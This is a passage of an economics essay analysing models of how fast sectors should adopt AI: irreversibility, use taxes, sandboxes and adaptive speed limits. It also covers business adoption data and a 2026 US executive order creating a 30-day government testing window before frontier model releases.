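The last column of the table shows the results when the chance of being stuck is halved. The best share of sectors using AI at year 20 rises from about 3 percent to about 22 percent, and full adoption comes almost ten years earlier.

In one example, a sector at year 20 produces 100 a year with the old technology and would produce 112.7 with the new one, a gain of 12.7. But the new technology would do damage of 1.5 times the sector's output. If η is 0.5, the expected loss is 19.0 a year, so the sector should wait. If η is 0.25 and the technology is the same, the expected loss is 9.5, so the sector should switch.

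The only reason to adopt slowly in this model is η, the chance that a sector gets stuck with the new technology. If η were zero, every sector should adopt the technology as soon as it became more productive. Sectors that can easily go back should therefore adopt earlier than equally dangerous sectors that can't.

A sector may fail to return to its old system because nobody kept that system working, or because nobody with authority is willing to go back. If the people in charge would go back only half the time, η is at least 0.5, however good the technical preparations are.

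The model probably overstates what a low η can achieve. In the model, any sector that isn't stuck can go back immediately and at no cost, but in practice the agency would have to pay both to keep a way back and to use it.

### Why firms move too fast

A firm that decides for itself compares the same gain with a smaller loss, because it counts only its private damages, γ, which may be much lower than the damage to society, δ. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this by setting private damages equal to the square root of social damages, so a firm in a sector with social damages of four times output counts only half of them. Under this assumption, firms finish adopting about 13 years too early in the slower-growth case and 19 years too early in the faster one.

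Firms have their own reasons to wait. Tewari finds that greater uncertainty about how good AI will become raises the value of waiting or running a pilot, but doesn't change the value of deploying now if a firm's payoff is proportional to AI's performance. But this uncertainty is about the firm's own profits, and it gives the firm no reason to avoid harming others.

A use tax can correct the difference. A firm would pay it for as long as it used the new technology before any disaster, at a yearly rate of

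τ = μλη × (δ − γ)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)

The tax should reflect the expected damage that the firm ignores, so it should be higher in sectors that are more likely to find their use of AI hard to reverse. A firm could then lower its tax by keeping its use of AI reversible, provided the regulator could verify this.

The agency could face a similar charge. Suppose its own budget would bear only 30 of the possible loss of 120, and claimants would bear the other 90. The agency would then value handing over now at 10 + 45 − 7.5 = 47.5, more than the 45 from waiting for full information. A charge of 0.25 × 90 = 22.5 for handing over before the results are in would reduce the value of handing over now to 25, so the agency would wait.

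The tax changes at a rate of g_N − λ(1 − μ). Growing capability raises it, and each year without a disaster lowers it. In the slower-growth case it falls by 1.4 percent a year at first, and in the faster case it hardly changes. It eventually falls to zero only if λ is greater than g_N. If disasters took 50 years to appear on average, λ would be 0.02 and the tax would keep rising in both cases.

Setting the right tax for each sector requires detailed knowledge of the damage AI could do there. A uniform tax requires less knowledge, but it can't change the order in which sectors adopt AI. Acemoglu and Lensman point out that AI-generated disinformation might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. Under a uniform tax, those platforms could still be among the first adopters.

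A temporary ban in selected sectors can change the order in which sectors adopt AI. Acemoglu and Lensman propose a "regulatory sandbox", in which sectors with social damages below a threshold may adopt it freely while the others must wait until a set date. They prove that some such sandbox is always better than no regulation if firms ignore part of the damage, and that adding a uniform tax improves it further. They compare this to the European Union's AI Act, which sets stricter rules for uses such as critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Decisions on welfare claims would be a strong candidate for a waiting period, since a wrongful refusal harms the claimant far more than the office.

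### When the developer knows more than the regulator

Acemoglu and Lensman's taxes and bans rely on a regulator who knows as much about the danger as the firms do. In practice, a developer often learns first and has little reason to report bad news that might lead to restrictions. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, look for a rule that works reasonably well whatever the developer learns.

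In the model, a developer raises the level of a technology, for example by training AI models with more computation, and privately learns as it does so whether the technology is beneficial or harmful. It can stop raising the level but can't lower it, because people who have learned to build something will always know how. For any given estimate of the danger, the developer wants to go further than the regulator does. The regulator can tax or subsidize each level of development, and it judges a policy by the worst result across all the ways the developer might learn.

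The best policy by this standard charges a fixed fee for taking part, adds no further tax up to a certain level of development, and bans going beyond that level. Koh and Sanguanmoo also call this a sandbox, but here the boundary is that level rather than a list of sectors.

Charging no further tax below the limit keeps the developer responsive to news. If the developer learns something bad enough to make it stop, the more cautious regulator would also want it to stop. The limit protects against "weak optimism", in which the developer is just hopeful enough to continue but the regulator would stop if it held the same belief.

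Suppose a developer gains 1 for each level if the technology is beneficial and loses 1 for each level if it is harmful. Society has the same gains and losses, except that a harmful technology does extra damage equal to a tenth of the square of the level. A developer who is 51 percent sure the technology is beneficial expects to gain 0.2 at level 10, while society expects to lose 4.7. At level 100, the developer expects to gain 2 and society expects to lose 488.

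Weak optimism is likely when harm is rare and sudden, because each period without harm gives the developer slightly more reason to continue. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that this pattern of learning is the worst under a wide range of policies. Under some of these policies, including a constant tax on each level, it can make society's expected loss grow without limit.

The drawback of the fixed limit is that a developer with excellent evidence that its technology is safe has to stop at the same level as one that is merely hopeful, because the regulator can't tell them apart. If the regulator also learns, it should raise or lower the limit as its estimate changes. Expertise inside the regulator is therefore valuable because it makes later decisions depend more closely on the facts, as a better inquiry did for the agency.

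### Speed limits

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a firm that learns both by doing, as it scales up a technology, and by waiting, as time passes at a given scale. The two can depend on each other, for example when a side effect becomes visible only after people have used a technology for long enough. Earlier, Acemoglu and Lensman modelled only learning by waiting, and Gans modelled learning by use.

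An adaptive speed limit is a ceiling on the level of the technology in each period. The ceiling rises when the regulator receives reassuring information and otherwise stays the same. The firm can choose any level below the ceiling without paying anything.

The regulator sets the ceiling at the path it would follow if it controlled the technology directly and had only its own information. By the first theorem, this speed limit gives the best guaranteed result, whatever else the firm learns and however much more willing it is to take risks than society.

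If the regulator caps deployment at the level it would have chosen itself, the outcome can't be worse than if it had made the decision. A firm at the ceiling is doing what the regulator would have done, and a firm that stays below it must either have bad news or expect to learn something worth waiting for. Since society has relatively more to lose from a harmful technology than the firm does, that caution is good for society too. The regulator can't guarantee a better outcome, because the firm may know nothing that the regulator doesn't.

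The second theorem shows that, among policies with this guarantee, only the adaptive speed limit would never give the regulator a reason to replace it later. This holds if the technology has a finite number of possible levels. If the regulator instead promised firms a rebate for reaching the ceiling, it would do better to cancel the rebate once a firm had started, because a firm with no rebate to earn is more willing to stop at the first bad sign. Firms could foresee this, so the promise would not be credible.

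Both theorems assume that the level of technology can never fall. Growth can stop after bad news, but the harm from the existing level continues. Caution therefore has to come before each increase, and the ceiling never falls.

This assumption fits knowledge and published model weights better than it fits a service that a company runs on its own servers. Use of a service can fall to zero in a day, as Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 showed. The agency example shows how much the assumption matters. If the truth will come out within a year whatever the agency does, and going back would cost the full 120, the best ceiling for the first year is zero. If going back would cost less than 40, the best ceiling is 100 percent of cases immediately. Applying a speed limit meant for an irreversible technology to a reversible one would give up the early savings without good reason.

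Koh and Sanguanmoo also consider time spent making a technology safer, for example through safety research or new institutions. If a harmful technology can become safe over time, and does so more slowly at larger scales, a speed limit is still the best policy. Going slowly then has a benefit that doesn't depend on learning.

Some think the 2023 call for a pause now looks premature, because more powerful AI systems have not caused significant harm and have taught people a great deal. Under Acemoglu and Lensman's learning rule, the lack of harm is weak evidence, since three years without a disaster would lower its estimated probability only from 20 percent to about 18 percent. The argument that people have learned a great deal is stronger, but it relies on learning by use, which Acemoglu and Lensman leave out.

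### Weak points

Acemoglu and Lensman assume for simplicity that learning doesn't depend on adoption, and defend this by arguing that people can gradually recognize many misuses before a technology is widespread. They accept that early adoption might help people learn, which could justify experiments in a few sectors, or might increase the risk. Their planner has no reason to run such experiments, so the 18 years of zero adoption in the example shouldn't be read as advice against pilots. The model also assumes that everyone notices a disaster immediately. If harm could go unnoticed for years, a period with no known disasters would be weaker evidence of safety.

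The numbers are also largely guesses. In the slower-growth case, changing one assumption at a time has these effects:

| Change | Best share of sectors at year 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 3% |
| η of 0.25 instead of 0.5 | 22% |
| Initial chance of disaster of 10% instead of 20% | 25% |
| New technology starts 10% more productive | 18% |
| Discount rate of 5% instead of 4% | 14% |
| Damage of 2 to 10 times output instead of 1 to 5 | 0% |

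Experts disagree about the chance of disaster by far more than a factor of two. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite a survey in which the 25th and 75th percentile estimates of extreme AI risk differed by a factor of about 100. A government therefore can't use this model to set a timetable. The direction of the η effect is more reliable, because a lower chance of being stuck favours earlier adoption at any of these values. Governments and firms can also change η, but can only estimate the chance of disaster.

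Damage in the model is limited to a multiple of output, at most five times in the example. That limit is high in money terms, since damage equal to output already cancels out everything a sector produces. The more serious problem is that only sectors using the new technology suffer damage. A planner can protect hospitals by keeping AI out of them, but this would not protect them from an engineered pandemic or a system that escaped its developer's control. Those dangers depend on how quickly developers build and release powerful models, which is closer to the "level" in Koh and Sanguanmoo's work. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume risk neutrality, and they cite the economist Charles Jones's research showing that risk aversion greatly affects how much existential risk is worth accepting for faster growth.

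Any limit on the pace of AI deployment is less valuable when rivals will not wait. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that researchers have reproduced Mythos-style reasoning about software vulnerabilities with open-weight systems.

### How fast businesses are adopting AI

Businesses appear to be adopting AI much faster than is optimal in Acemoglu and Lensman's example. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7 percent had used it to produce goods or services in September 2023, and about 10 percent by late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau broadened the question to cover any business function, so figures from before and after the change are not comparable. On the new question, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (Kent Applied, 2026) shows a rise from 17.3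 percent that month to 24.6 percent in early October 2026. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) gives an average of 40.7 percent for businesses with at least 250 employees.

Other measures are higher. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026. Benaich (2026) warns in *AI adoption in 2026* that use, payment and financial return are separate things to measure. The payments data count a business as an adopter even if it bought only one chatbot subscription.

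In the model, a sector that adopts AI switches all its production over and may be unable to switch back. By contrast, *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that 69 percent of firms used AI but that executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. In the Census Bureau's survey from November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7 percent of businesses said AI had not changed their total employment in the past six months.

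Most adopters, then, probably still employ the people who did the work before, like an agency that has given its caseworkers an AI assistant instead of dismissing them. This could change even without a rise in the adoption rate if firms that already use AI stopped maintaining their earlier way of working. The number of firms that use AI is less useful for judging whether adoption is too fast than the number that could no longer manage without it, which none of these figures measures.

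### Staged release and the 30-day window

The most advanced models now often reach the public in stages, which resembles a speed limit. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos 5 is one example. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* reported in late June 2026 that OpenAI was apparently limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request.

An executive order signed on June 2, 2026 adds a voluntary period of government access before release. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the order gave agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities. The National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order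 states that it authorizes no mandatory licensing, but NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that a benchmark that can show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold would also lay the groundwork for a workable mandatory system.

An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The 30-day period ends when the developer's trusted partners receive the model, so the public may have to wait longer.

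Waiting 30 days provides almost no information by itself. Under Acemoglu and Lensman's learning rule, a month without a disaster lowers a 20 percent estimated probability of disaster by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The value of the 30-day window therefore has to come from what testers do during it.

A short test can be worthwhile even if it catches few failures. If the agency delayed its handover by 30 days for an inquiry that raised no false alarms, it would lose about 0.8 in savings, and the delay would be worthwhile if the inquiry caught more than about 3 percent of failures. A 90-day inquiry would have to catch about 9 percent. On these figures, the longer window in the draft would have been better only if the two extra months of testing revealed substantially more than the first month.

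How much testers can find in a month depends on the type of danger. They can give a model a set of hacking tasks and see within days whether it succeeds. A month also seems long enough to find some faults, since outside researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards within three days of its release.

But a test of hacking ability would not measure wrongful refusals, however long it lasted. A month is also too short for the agency to observe caseworkers losing their skills, claimants changing their behaviour or other offices coming to depend on the system. Just Security notes that a drug regulator can test a single compound with a known formula, and that this approach fits frontier AI imperfectly. Governments could look for harms that take longer to appear in the later stages of a release, if they collected the evidence and could still restrict the model afterwards.

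The results must also be able to change later release decisions. A speed limit works because firms can't exceed it and the regulator raises it only in response to evidence. The American framework is formally voluntary, though the government used a separate legal power to restrict Fable 5 ten days after the president signed the order. The administration completed the framework in August, but CBS News reported in September, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), that the administration had not published it. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* in October that it was still unclear which models the framework covered. Developers and outside experts therefore can't check which findings would delay a release or allow a wider one.
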